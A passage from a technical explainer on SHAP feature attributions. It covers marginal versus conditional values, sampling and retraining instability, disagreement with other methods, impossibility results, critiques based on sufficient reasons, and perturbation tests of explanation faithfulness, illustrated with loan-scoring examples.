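Here f is the model, x is the applicant, S̄ is the set of absent features, r is a single reference row and X is a random row of the data. Fixed-reference SHAP takes the absent features' values from r. Marginal SHAP takes them from many rows in turn and averages the model's outputs, whether or not the borrowed values are plausible alongside the applicant's own. Conditional SHAP averages only over people who share the applicant's values for the features in S. Marginal SHAP is also called "interventional" SHAP, and conditional SHAP is also called "observational"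 SHAP.

Marginal and conditional SHAP give the same values when the features are unrelated. An example with two identical features shows how much they can differ. Suppose a model's score is 100 × I, where income I is equally often 0 or 1. The data also contain Z, an exact copy of I from another source, which the model ignores. For one applicant, both features are 1, so the score is 100.

| | Fixed reference (I = 0, Z = 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
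|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature present | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Output with only I present | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Output with only Z present | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Output with both present | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **SHAP value of I** | **100** | **50** | **25** |
| **SHAP value of Z** | **0** | **0** | **25** |

The marginal and conditional columns differ only in the row where Z alone is present. Marginal SHAP draws I from the whole population, half of whom have an income of 0, so the average output is 50. Conditional SHAP draws I only from people whose Z is 1, all of whom also have I = 1, so the output is 100. Averaging over the two orders of adding the features gives I a marginal value of ½(50 + 50) = 50 and a conditional value of ½(50 + 0) = 25.

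Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each rule suits a different question. Marginal SHAP is "true to the model" because a feature the model never uses always gets zero. Conditional SHAP is "true to the data" because it credits any feature that carries information about the output. A rejected applicant who asks what the bank's model used needs the marginal values. Someone who asks how much each fact, learned one at a time, would help predict the score needs the conditional values.

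For the first use, Chen and colleagues trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a lending website. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and then set up to ten of them to the average, one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was close to guaranteed and mostly illustrates the definition of marginal SHAP values, because the model was linear. In a linear model, the marginal SHAP value of a feature is exactly the change in log-odds from setting that feature to its average.

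Their second use was a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a type of model that tends to use only a few genes from each related group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values also gave credit to genes related to the ones the model used. But when Chen and colleagues tried a type of model that spreads weight over related genes, marginal SHAP values reflected the relationships in the data better. A researcher interested in the biology can therefore change the model instead of switching to conditional values.

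Conditional SHAP values can also point to a hidden proxy. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from four features of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still attributed part of the predictions to body mass index, because it is related to features such as waist size. An auditor could use this to check whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developer excluded, though Chen and colleagues note that simpler correlation checks can do the same.

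Conditional SHAP values are riskier than marginal ones for a credit denial notice. In the income example, they would give a quarter of the score to Z, which a US lender could not cite because its model never scored it. But marginal SHAP runs the model on impossible people, such as an applicant with I = 0 and Z = 1. This drawback led Nair and colleagues to group related features. If I and Z count as one feature, that feature gets 50 under both methods.

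*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight SHAP variants on financial and medical risk data, including one that draws each absent feature separately and one that draws only from people with a particular output. The variants fell into families that ranked features similarly, but none made fraud analysts more accurate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that when features are related, "the SHAP value" is undefined unless the report names the rule for drawing absent features.

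### What TreeSHAP does by default

For models made of decision trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP can compute exact SHAP values without trying every group of features. The values are exact for the chosen method of handling absent features, and the SHAP library offers two. The interventional option computes marginal values from reference data that the user supplies. The path-dependent option needs no reference data. When it reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went down each.

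Users can switch between these options without noticing. Since version 0.47, the library has used the interventional option by default if the user supplies reference data, and the path-dependent option otherwise. Another library, shapiq, uses the path-dependent option by default. Two analysts with the same model and applicant can therefore produce different charts when features are related, and the charts may not show why.

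The path-dependent option can give different values from the conditional rule defined above, although it is sometimes described as conditional. In the income example, a tree can compute the score with a single split on I. Z is not in that tree, so path-dependent TreeSHAP gives it 0, while conditional SHAP gives it 25.

The library also has a fast approximation, off by default, that considers only one order of adding the features. In the loan example, a single order gives late payments either 40 points or none, but their SHAP value is 20.

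### Whether the values add up

For each case, the SHAP values and the base value should add up to the model's output. The SHAP library checks this automatically for tree models when it explains their raw output. A failed check usually means there is a practical mistake, such as comparing log-odds with a probability or computing the SHAP values and the predictions with the rows in different orders.

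Passing this check is only weak evidence that the values for individual features are right. In the income example, the marginal values (50 and 0) and the conditional values (25 and 25) each add up to 100 when combined with the base value of 50. Values of 0 for income and 50 for its unused copy would also pass, though they are wrong under either rule. The check is weaker still for KernelSHAP, the library's method for models of any kind, because that method forces its estimates to add up, however rough they are.

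### How much the values vary between runs

An exact calculation has to consider every group of features, and the number of groups doubles with each feature added. Twenty features form 1,048,576 groups. KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of them and finds the feature values that best reproduce the results, by minimising

$$\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Bigl[v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

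where d is the number of features, φ₀ is the base value and π(S) is the weight on group S. The weights are largest for groups that contain very few features or nearly all of them. With four features, for example, a group of one or three has a weight of 1/4, and a group of two has 1/8. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every group included, the solution is exactly the set of Shapley values.

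According to the SHAP documentation, the default sample size is 2,048 plus twice the number of features. For a model with twenty features, that is only 2,088, or about 0.2% of the groups. KernelSHAP also keeps only the ten strongest features by default, so a zero for any other feature results from this setting and doesn't show that the model didn't use it.

The reference rows are a second source of sampling error. Suppose an analyst estimates marginal SHAP in the income example from 100 random rows. If 46 of them have an income of 1, the base value is 46 and income gets 54. If 55 do, the base value is 55 and income gets 45. The standard error is 5 points with 100 rows and 2.5 points with 400, so halving the error takes four times as many rows. The base value and SHAP values add up to 100 in every run, so checking the sum won't detect this error.

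Repeated runs show how much the SHAP values vary with random sampling. The analyst keeps the model, the applicant and the settings the same, draws new reference rows and new groups of features each time, and records the average and spread of each feature's SHAP value. If two features' values are closer together than they typically move between runs, their order on the chart is unreliable. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices, can make a chart repeatable but does not make it more accurate. *Improving KernelSHAP*, a 2020 paper on estimating Shapley values, provides methods for computing confidence intervals and detecting when the estimates have settled, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how many samples are enough.

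Hwang and colleagues measured how often rerunning SHAP changes the top-ranked features. They used four datasets, five types of model, 100 reference rows and five runs per case. In one example, a neural network classed a loan applicant as a bad risk with high confidence. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in another run on the same model and applicant.

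The problem was most severe for a neural network trained on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. When Hwang and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same borrower, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons. On two much smaller datasets, the feature that usually came first did so in 96% to 97% of runs. The values moved little in either case, and by a standard distance measure, almost no differences between sets of values exceeded the threshold. The top feature could still change because small movements are enough to reorder features that are nearly tied. Run-to-run error that is harmless in a bar chart can therefore be serious in a notice that lists the top reasons.

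Summarizing the reference data can make the runs agree without making them right. For large datasets, the SHAP documentation suggests k-means, which replaces the data with a small number of typical rows. Hwang and colleagues tested k-means summaries and random rows on a decision tree, comparing the explanations with ones that used the full reference data. With k-means, 89% of explanations exceeded their threshold for disagreement on the top three features, against 6% with random rows. The k-means results were steady because each run computed nearly the same values, but it computed them against reference data that differed slightly from the full set.

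Repeating the calculation for every case can take a long time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a single graphics processor to compute one set of explanations for 9,000 borrowers. A developer can instead repeat it for a sample of cases, as long as the sample includes some where the top features have similar SHAP values.

### How much the values vary when the model is retrained

Training often involves random choices too, so two models built from the same data with the same settings can differ. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models to predict default among 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models were about equally good at ranking risky customers above safe ones, as measured by the area under the ROC curve, which ranged from 0.774 to 0.781.

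For each model, Lin and Wang added up the sizes of every feature's SHAP values over all customers and ranked the 79 features by the total. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical:

$$W=\frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here m is the number of rankings, n is the number of features, and S is the sum of squared differences between each feature's total rank and the average total. W was 0.9775, which is very high. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four.

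The middle of the ranking was far less stable. An indicator for carrying a balance in August 2005 had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Even fourth place varied, with the size of the September payment ranked there in 49 models and the September bill in 39. W can still be high because features that always rank near the top or bottom contribute most to S, and many of the 79 features were indicators for rare events that almost always ranked near the bottom.

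The rankings cover all customers together, so they do not show whether one refused customer would get the same reasons from each model. Lin and Wang still suggest that a feature with an unstable rank may be unsuitable for an adverse action notice, but this confuses an arbitrary model with an inaccurate reason. A notice has to describe the model that made the decision, and a reason can be accurate for that model even if retraining would change it. If the reasons depend on a random seed, the lender should ask whether its model is arbitrary, but leaving out the true reason would make the notice wrong.

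The income example shows that correct explanations can differ between models that give applicants the same scores. Suppose one model computes 100 × I and another computes 100 × Z. They give every real applicant the same score because Z is a copy of I. Marginal SHAP correctly gives income 50 and its copy 0 in the first model, and the reverse in the second. Conditional SHAP gives 25 to each in both models, which looks more stable but doesn't show which record each model uses. If a clerk enters one of the records wrongly, the models will disagree, and only the marginal values show which record affects each model's score. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies real models and finds that accurate ones can agree in their predictions but differ in their SHAP values.

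To find out where the variation comes from, Hwang and colleagues change one source of randomness at a time. They first rerun the explanation on the same trained model, then retrain the model while keeping the explanation's settings fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on their two small datasets, and rerunning the explanation caused more on the two large ones. Using more samples to compute the explanation reduces only the variation from reruns. If most of the variation comes from retraining, the developer has to make the model itself more stable, for instance by training it on more data.

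### When SHAP disagrees with other methods

Many developers also compare SHAP with other kinds of feature attribution. LIME runs the model on many altered versions of an input and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Gradient methods are based on how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about such comparisons. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They judged disagreement mainly by which features came top, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the numbers from different methods couldn't be compared directly.

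Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, text and images, and found that the methods often disagreed. They also showed conflicting explanations to another 25 data scientists, 86% of whom either used improvised rules to choose between explanations or did not know how to choose.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the conflict to how methods fill in absent features and how they treat features that act together. In one of its examples, three methods disagree without any of them making an error. The model contains the term 3X₁X₂, where X₁ averages 0 and X₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. When both equal 1, a method that adds X₁ while every other feature is absent gives it 0 for this term. A method that adds X₁ after all the others gives it 3, and SHAP splits the joint effect and gives it 1.5.

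Herbinger and colleagues reduce the conflict between the methods by dividing the data into regions. Among cases where X₂ is 1, all three methods give X₁ a value of 3. They agree because they compare cases only within that region, so a chart made this way has to state which cases it covers.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends a similar order of checks. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output using the same features, then compares their reference data and how they handle absent features. Next, the analyst measures each method's sampling error with a larger run. A conflict counts as a real disagreement between the methods only if it remains after these steps.

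Agreement between methods is harder to interpret. *XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on German credit data, and treats agreement as evidence that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique. This is reasonable as a check on the calculation, because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP should give nearly the same values if they use the same reference data and the same rule. A large gap then means that one of them was computed incorrectly.

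Agreement between methods does not show that an explanation is faithful, because the methods can share a weakness. *XAI-Units*, a 2025 set of tests for explanation methods, found that KernelSHAP and LIME both tended to do worse on strongly non-linear models. Consistent results from a single method can also be weak evidence. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME picked out the same top feature in all 27 models trained on a wine-quality dataset, for essentially every test input. LIME therefore got a perfect consistency score, but the paper attributes this to a lack of differences to test and does not count it as validation. Model owners can also make explanations such as SHAP and LIME charts look harmless, so auditors need access to the model itself.

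## What a correct SHAP value does not tell you

A correctly calculated SHAP value can still lead a careful reader to a false conclusion about the model. It gives a feature's share of the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for the reference. People who consult an explanation often want to know something else, such as how the output would change if that feature changed.

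### Two ways to misread a correct value

The loan model 10 + 20D + 40DL gives a score of 70 to an applicant with high debt (D = 1) and late payments (L = 1), and the SHAP value of late payments is 20. Clearing the late payments would lower the score by 40, to 30, although the applicant may conclude from the SHAP value that it would fall by only 20. All 40 points for having both problems would disappear, but the SHAP value assigns only half of them to late payments.

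Debt has the same problem. Its SHAP value is 40, but clearing the debt would lower the score by 60. The two separate falls add up to 100, but the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score is only 60, so no set of numbers that adds up to the gap could match both falls.

A positive SHAP value also does not mean that increasing the feature would raise the model's output, though readers may take it that way. Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0 when the feature is 0, rises by 10 for each unit up to 5, and falls by 10 for each unit after that. For an input of 6, the output is 40, so the feature's SHAP value measured against a reference of 0 is +40. That value correctly compares an input of 6 with an input of 0, but raising the input from 6 to 7 lowers the output to 30.

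### The impossibility theorem

A reader might hope to avoid these mistakes with a more careful rule, such as trusting only large values or looking at all the features together. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that for many models no such rule can be relied on. Their theorem covers every feature attribution method with two properties, completeness and linearity:

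$$\sum_i \phi_i(f,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

$$\phi_i(af+bg,\,x)=a\,\phi_i(f,x)+b\,\phi_i(g,x)$$

Here f and g are models, x is the input, X is a random row of the reference data, and a and b are any numbers. Completeness is another name for local accuracy, here measured from the average output. Linearity means that if a developer adds two models' outputs, the attributions add in the same way. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a neural network's slopes along a path from the reference to the input.

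Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. The reader has a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and answers it from the attributions alone. The test's sensitivity is the chance of answering yes when the truth is yes, and its specificity is the chance of answering no when the truth is no, each taken for the model on which the test does worst. Someone who ignores the explanation and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Any other rate of guessing also gives a total of 1. The theorem states that a reader of the attributions cannot guarantee a better total:

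$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

The model with a peak at 5 and a straight-line model whose output rises by 6⅔ per unit both give 0 for an input of 0 and 40 for an input of 6, so the SHAP value is +40 in both. Raising the input from 6 to 7 lowers the first model's output but raises the second's. If a reader who sees +40 predicts a rise with probability p, the prediction is right with probability p for the straight line and 1 − p for the model with the peak, which averages 50% whatever p is.

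A larger set of reference data wouldn't separate the two models in general. With one feature, SHAP subtracts the model's average output on the reference data from its output for the applicant, and the model's curve can bend at values far from the applicant's to produce any average. Adding features doesn't help the reader tell the models apart either. If both models also add the same terms for income and age, those features have the same SHAP values in both.

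This argument relies on two assumptions. The class of possible models has to include ones that behave differently near the input but compensate elsewhere, which neural networks can easily do. The reference data also have to include values away from the input, because bending the curve where there are no reference data would not change the average.

### Where the theorem does not apply

Linear models are too simple to meet the first assumption. In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the feature's value minus its average. If the weight is 2 and an applicant is 3 units below average, the SHAP value is 2 × −3 = −6. Someone who knows that the model is linear can divide −6 by −3 to recover the weight. The negative sign alone would still mislead, since raising this feature raises the output.

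It also helps to know that each feature can push the output in only one direction, as in the loan model, because SHAP values computed with a single reference row then show which direction that is. They still don't show how much the output would change if a feature changed, as the applicant mistakenly assumed they did for late payments.

The proof in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* covers marginal SHAP but not conditional SHAP. Switching to conditional SHAP doesn't avoid the problem, though. The two versions are identical in a model with one feature, so the example with the peak applies to both.

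The theorem is also about the worst case, so SHAP values may still be a good guide to most models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by showing that even for simple models, the sign of an attribution can be wrong at least a quarter of the time. For the model with the peak, it is wrong half the time. If the reference values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the average output is 25, and the SHAP value is positive for inputs between 2.5 and 7.5. But the output rises only until the input reaches 5 and then falls, so the sign gives the wrong direction for inputs below 2.5 and for those between 5 and 7.5.

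They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used 20 examples to test how well different methods answered practical questions. Some questions were about recourse (whether changing a feature would move the output the way a user wants). Others were about spurious features (whether the output near an input depends on a feature that should not matter). For comparison, a direct check ran the model on 20 altered copies of the input for each feature, while SHAP used 100 × 500 samples.

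Bilodeau and colleagues plotted the results as ROC curves, which show how many true cases a method catches at each rate of false alarms. Random guessing produces a diagonal line. The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to that line, while the direct check could outperform many of the more complex methods. They give no summary score for each method, so it is hard to say how large the shortfall was overall. The direct check had an obvious advantage because it measured exactly what the questions were about, but a user with one of these questions could have run the same check.

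### Features that guarantee the output

João Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé have developed a separate criticism of SHAP. They start from minimal sufficient reasons, which they call abductive explanations. A set of features is a minimal sufficient reason if fixing their values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take, and removing any feature from the set breaks that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

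SHAP values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. A small model that Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, use as an example has two yes-or-no features, here called A and B:

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain has A = 1 and B = 1, and its output is 1. Fixing A = 1 guarantees this output, because both rows with A = 1 give 1. Fixing B = 1 does not, because the output can then be 1.5 or 1. A is therefore relevant and B is irrelevant.

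To compute the SHAP values, Létoffé and colleagues treat all four rows as equally likely. The average output is 0.75 with neither feature fixed, 1 with A fixed at 1, 1.25 with B fixed at 1, and 1 with both fixed. Adding A first raises the average output by 0.25, and adding it after B lowers it by 0.25. These changes average to 0, which is A's SHAP value. Adding B first raises the average output by 0.5, and adding it after A changes nothing, so B's SHAP value is 0.25. B therefore gets all the credit, although it is irrelevant and A is the only feature that guarantees the output.

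Changing the reference doesn't solve the problem. If the reference is a single row with A = 0 and B = 0, A gets 0.5 and B gets 1.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examines all 65,536 possible models with four yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. In 99.67% of the models, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero Shapley value for at least one input, and in 61.72% an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. These percentages include models in which only one of the 16 inputs is affected. Across all 1,048,576 combinations of model and input, there were 105,184 cases of misranking, or about one for every ten combinations.

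Most of those models are arbitrary tables that nobody would train. Huang and Marques-Silva also examined models derived from decision trees trained on six public datasets. The share of inputs for which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one ranged from 3.1% to 59.4%. These calculations used exact Shapley values, so sampling error cannot explain the result. But they gave equal weight to every possible input, including combinations of feature values that may never occur in practice.

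One possible objection was that averaging yes-or-no classes makes little sense because they are not really numbers. The 2024 paper answers this with examples whose output is a number that varies smoothly with the features.

### The corrected scores

The critics' first verdict was severe. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), by Marques-Silva and Huang, called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". They later traced the fault to the quantity that SHAP divides up rather than to Shapley's way of dividing it. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, keep Shapley's formula but replace the average output with a test of sufficiency:

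$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the features in } S \text{ guarantee the output}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A feature now gets credit only when adding it turns a group of features that doesn't guarantee the output into one that does, so an irrelevant feature always gets 0. In the example above, adding A has this effect in both orders and adding B has it in neither, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.

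The corrected scores lose information about how much each feature changes the model's output. For the loan applicant who scores 70, debt and late payments are both necessary to guarantee that result, so each gets a corrected score of ½ and postcode gets 0. These scores no longer show that debt adds 20 points by itself, or that the output is measured in points.

When a model is complex, it is also hard to check whether a group of features guarantees an output. The critics' software, nuSHAP, therefore checks only a sample of inputs. It treats a group as sufficient if every sampled input with the same values for those features has the same output. This can make a group seem sufficient when it is not. For example, if no two people in the sample have exactly the same income, income alone will seem to guarantee each person's output. The definition lets an analyst count similar incomes as equal,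 but then the scores depend on how similar they have to be.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven datasets, using 50 inputs from most of them. They measured the overlap near the top of the rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, 0.70 for one of the small logical datasets and 0 for images of handwritten digits. They describe these results as "essentially no correlation". That is not a fair description of the iris result, even though rankings of four flower measurements will overlap more by chance than rankings of hundreds of pixels. They also conclude that SHAP was misleading in almost all tests, which assumes that nuSHAP's corrected scores are the right standard. The comparison cannot establish this.

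In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) argue that the most significant conclusions of the many publications that build on SHAP "ought to be reassessed".

### How far the defence of SHAP goes

SHAP values divide the difference between a model's output and a reference value among the input features. The definition does not require them to identify the features that guarantee the output.

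This reply works well for one of Huang and Marques-Silva's most extreme cases, in which an irrelevant feature gets −0.172 and each of the three relevant features gets only 0.120. In that model, the output is always 1 when the irrelevant feature is 1. Here that feature is 0, but the other three guarantee an output of 1 anyway. Fixing the irrelevant feature at 0 lowers the average output from about 0.81 to 0.63, and its negative SHAP value reflects this. Someone asking what counted against the output would be right to look at that feature, even though it belongs to no minimal sufficient reason.

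Relevance can also mislead a person who plans to change several features, because a feature that is irrelevant now can matter once another one changes. In the model with A and B, B is irrelevant because A is 1. If A changes to 0, B determines whether the output is 1.5 or −0.5.

The defence is weaker for what SHAP's supporters have promised. Huang and Marques-Silva quote an influential 2010 paper on Shapley values in machine learning, which says that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. This is true if "no influence" has its formal meaning, that adding the feature never changes the average output, whichever features are already present. B does not meet that definition, because adding it changes the average output when A is absent. But a user who learns that B cannot affect the output while A keeps its current value would probably say that B has no influence.

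The guarantee that a feature without influence gets 0 also doesn't hold in reverse. A feature with a value of 0 may have a great deal of influence, as A does. An auditor who sees a zero next to a sensitive feature therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't use it.

People who use SHAP often add claims that its definition does not support. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* correctly explains that the values add up to the difference between a prediction and the average output, but it also states that a positive value means the feature "generally increases the output of the model". This second claim is a misreading, and it fails for the model with the peak.

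A large SHAP value also does not show that a feature is related to the outcome in the real world. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, SHAP and several other methods give non-zero importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model cancel out noise. Suppose a skin sensor's reading is the sum of a patient's fever and the room temperature, and a model subtracts the room temperature to recover the fever. Room temperature gets a non-zero SHAP value because the model uses it, even if it is unrelated to who is ill. The value is faithful to the model, but a doctor would be wrong to look for a medical reason behind it.

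The call to reassess published work is therefore too broad in one respect, because it includes papers that used SHAP only to describe how a model's outputs differ from the average, and those don't need correcting on this account. Papers do need other evidence if they used SHAP values to decide which features a prediction depended on, whether those features raised or lowered it, or what causes a disease.

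Some SHAP values mislead because they explain the wrong output. For the applicant with two records of the same debt and a late payment, each of the three entries has a SHAP value of 30. Yet the late payment is irrelevant to the refusal, since the lender refuses anyone with a debt record and accepts everyone else. If the analyst applies SHAP to the decision instead of the score, with the same reference, each debt record gets ½ and the late payment gets 0, just as under the corrected scores. This is worth doing whenever the question is about a decision, but it doesn't solve the problem in general, because the outputs in Huang and Marques-Silva's four-feature models were already decisions.

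### Asking the model directly

If a developer can run the model, the simplest way to answer a question about its behaviour is often to change the input and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the user's task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on that task.

The developer starts with a question that names a change and a result, such as "Would the lender still refuse me without this debt record?" A question like "Is debt important?" is too vague. The developer then decides which values are realistic and which other features have to change with them. A change in total debt, for instance, also changes the ratio of debt to income. The developer then runs the model on the original input and the changed versions, and records both the score and the decision for each. The developer should report the answer with the range of changes tried.

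In the example of the lender with the duplicate records, the applicant scores 100 and wants to know what would have to change for the lender to approve the loan. No single removal is enough, and of the three possible pairs, only removing both debt records works. The developer needs seven runs of the model to find this, including the original. The three SHAP values, which are 30 each, would not have shown the answer.

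The number of runs depends on the question. The counts below are for a model with ten features, each with 20 other values worth trying.

| What the developer computes | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| The effect of one named change | 2 |
| The effect of moving one feature to each of its 20 other values | 21 |
| The same for all ten features, one at a time | 201 |
| The effect of changing every pair of features to every combination of other values | 18,001 |
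| Exact marginal SHAP values with 100 reference rows | about 102,000 |

The last figure comes from running 1,024 groups of features with 100 reference rows each. Bilodeau and colleagues also derive a formula for how many queries a direct test needs, which gives about 20,000 for ten features. Their experiments used 20 altered copies per feature, which would be 200 queries for ten features.

When there are too many possible changes to try them all, the developer can draw realistic changes at random and count how many alter the decision. If 300 random changes all leave it the same, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such changes would alter it. This doesn't rule out a rare exception, as a minimal sufficient reason would.

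Direct queries take the least computation when the question involves only a few features. They are also more reliable than an attribution for such questions, because the developer measures the answer instead of inferring it from a share of some other difference. They lose their computational advantage with decision trees, for which TreeSHAP is available. They become impractical when a model has thousands of features and the developer doesn't know which ones to ask about. SHAP values can then suggest where to look, though a feature with a value near zero may still matter.

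Even a direct query shows only what the model would do. Lowering a blood marker in the input may reduce a patient's predicted risk, but a drug that lowers the marker may still not help the patient. Impossible combinations of input values can also make a query misleading, as they do with marginal SHAP.

Rejected applicants usually cannot run the lender's model, but the lender can run it for them and report the result in a sentence: "Removing one of the two debt records would not change our decision, but removing both would."

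## Testing an explanation by changing the model's inputs

Running a model on changed inputs can also show whether an explanation of it is accurate. If a chart attributes more of a score to late payments than to debt, removing the late payments should usually lower the score more than removing the debt. A perturbation test makes many such changes and compares the model's responses with what the explanation implies.

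### The procedure

Most perturbation tests of feature attributions follow the same steps:

1. Choose the cases. A random sample of the inputs the model will meet in use is a good start, with extra cases from any group that matters especially, such as applicants near the cut-off.
2. Choose what replaces a removed feature. It could be a reference applicant's value, the average colour of a set of photographs, or nothing at all where a word used to be.
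3. Remove the features in the order in which the explanation ranks them, in small batches if there are thousands. Alternatively, start with every feature replaced and restore them in that order.
4. After each step, record the model's score for its original output, on the scale that the explanation uses.
5. Repeat the test with random rankings and with the explanation's own ranking reversed.
6. Average the results over the cases and report the uncertainty. Every ranking runs on the same cases, so the tester should compare rankings case by case before averaging.

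The random rankings show what an explanation with no information would score. Comparing a ranking with its reverse also checks the test. If both score equally well, either the ranking is uninformative or the test cannot detect the difference.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Suppose a lender's risk score adds 10 points for each credit card, each late payment, each recent application for credit and each $1,000 of net debt. An applicant with four cards, three late payments, two applications and $1,000 of net debt scores 100. If the tester removes each feature in turn by setting it to zero, the score falls by 40, 30, 20 and 10 points respectively.

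A deletion curve plots the score as the tester removes the features one by one. The area under the curve is its average height, so a smaller area means the score fell sooner.

| Order of removal | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest first | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Random, on average | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Smallest first | 100 | 90 | 70 | 40 | 0 | 62.5 |

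The first area is (100/2 + 60 + 30 + 10 + 0/2) / 4 = 37.5, with the two end points counting half.

One case is weak evidence, because 4 of the 24 possible orders have an area of 40 or less, so a random ranking does that well one time in six. The areas of random rankings have a standard deviation of about 7.2, so their average over 100 cases like this one would have a standard error of about 0.7. An explanation that averaged 45 over those cases would be clearly better than chance.

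An insertion curve starts with every feature replaced and restores the highest-ranked ones first. In the example, the score rises from 0 to 40, 70, 90 and 100. The area under the curve is 62.5, and for insertion a larger area is better.

The two curves can give conflicting results, just as comprehensiveness and sufficiency can. An example is the earlier model with two records of the same debt, which starts at 10 points, adds 60 if either record is present and adds 30 for a late payment. The ranking "one debt record, late payment, other debt record" has an area of 75 on both curves, and every other kind of ranking has 65 on both. That ranking is therefore the best on insertion and the worst on deletion.

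Some researchers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number, as Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) do in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. In this example the result is 0 for every ranking, which hides the disagreement.

### Testing the numbers as well as the order

Both curves use only the ranking. An attribution of 4, 3, 2 and 1 points would get the same areas as 40, 30, 20 and 10, although it accounts for only 10 of the applicant's 100 points. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests the numbers too. For removing groups of features, it is

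$$\text{infidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Bigl[\sum_{i\in G_j}\phi_i-\bigl(f(x)-f(x_{\setminus G_j})\bigr)\Bigr]^2$$

where G₁ to G_N are the groups that the tester removes, φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, f is the model and x is the input. The inner sum is the fall in score that the explanation predicts, and the round bracket is the actual fall. Lower is better.

When the tester replaces features with zero, the attribution of 40, 30, 20 and 10 has an infidelity of 0, whichever groups of features the tester removes. If the tester removes one feature at a time, the attribution of 4, 3, 2 and 1 has an infidelity of 607.5, which corresponds to a typical error of about 25 points per feature.

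"Infidelity" can refer to different measures. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the correlation between predicted and actual falls. Under that definition, the attribution of 4, 3, 2 and 1 gets a perfect score even though its numbers are too small, because they are all too small by the same factor. A test report should therefore give the formula and the groups.

### How the replacement value can reverse a result

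Now suppose the tester replaces removed features with the values of a typical customer, who has three credit cards, no late payments, no recent applications and $3,000 in savings. Replacing the applicant's four cards with three lowers the score by only 10 points. Replacing the applicant's $1,000 of debt with $3,000 of savings lowers it by 40. The features are now worth 10, 30, 20 and 40 points.

The original ranking produces scores of 100, 90, 60, 40 and 0. Its area is 60, which is worse than the random average of 50, although the model, the applicant and the explanation have not changed. The ranking compares the applicant with someone whose inputs are all zero, not with a typical customer. SHAP values computed with the typical customer as the reference would rank net debt first and score 37.5.

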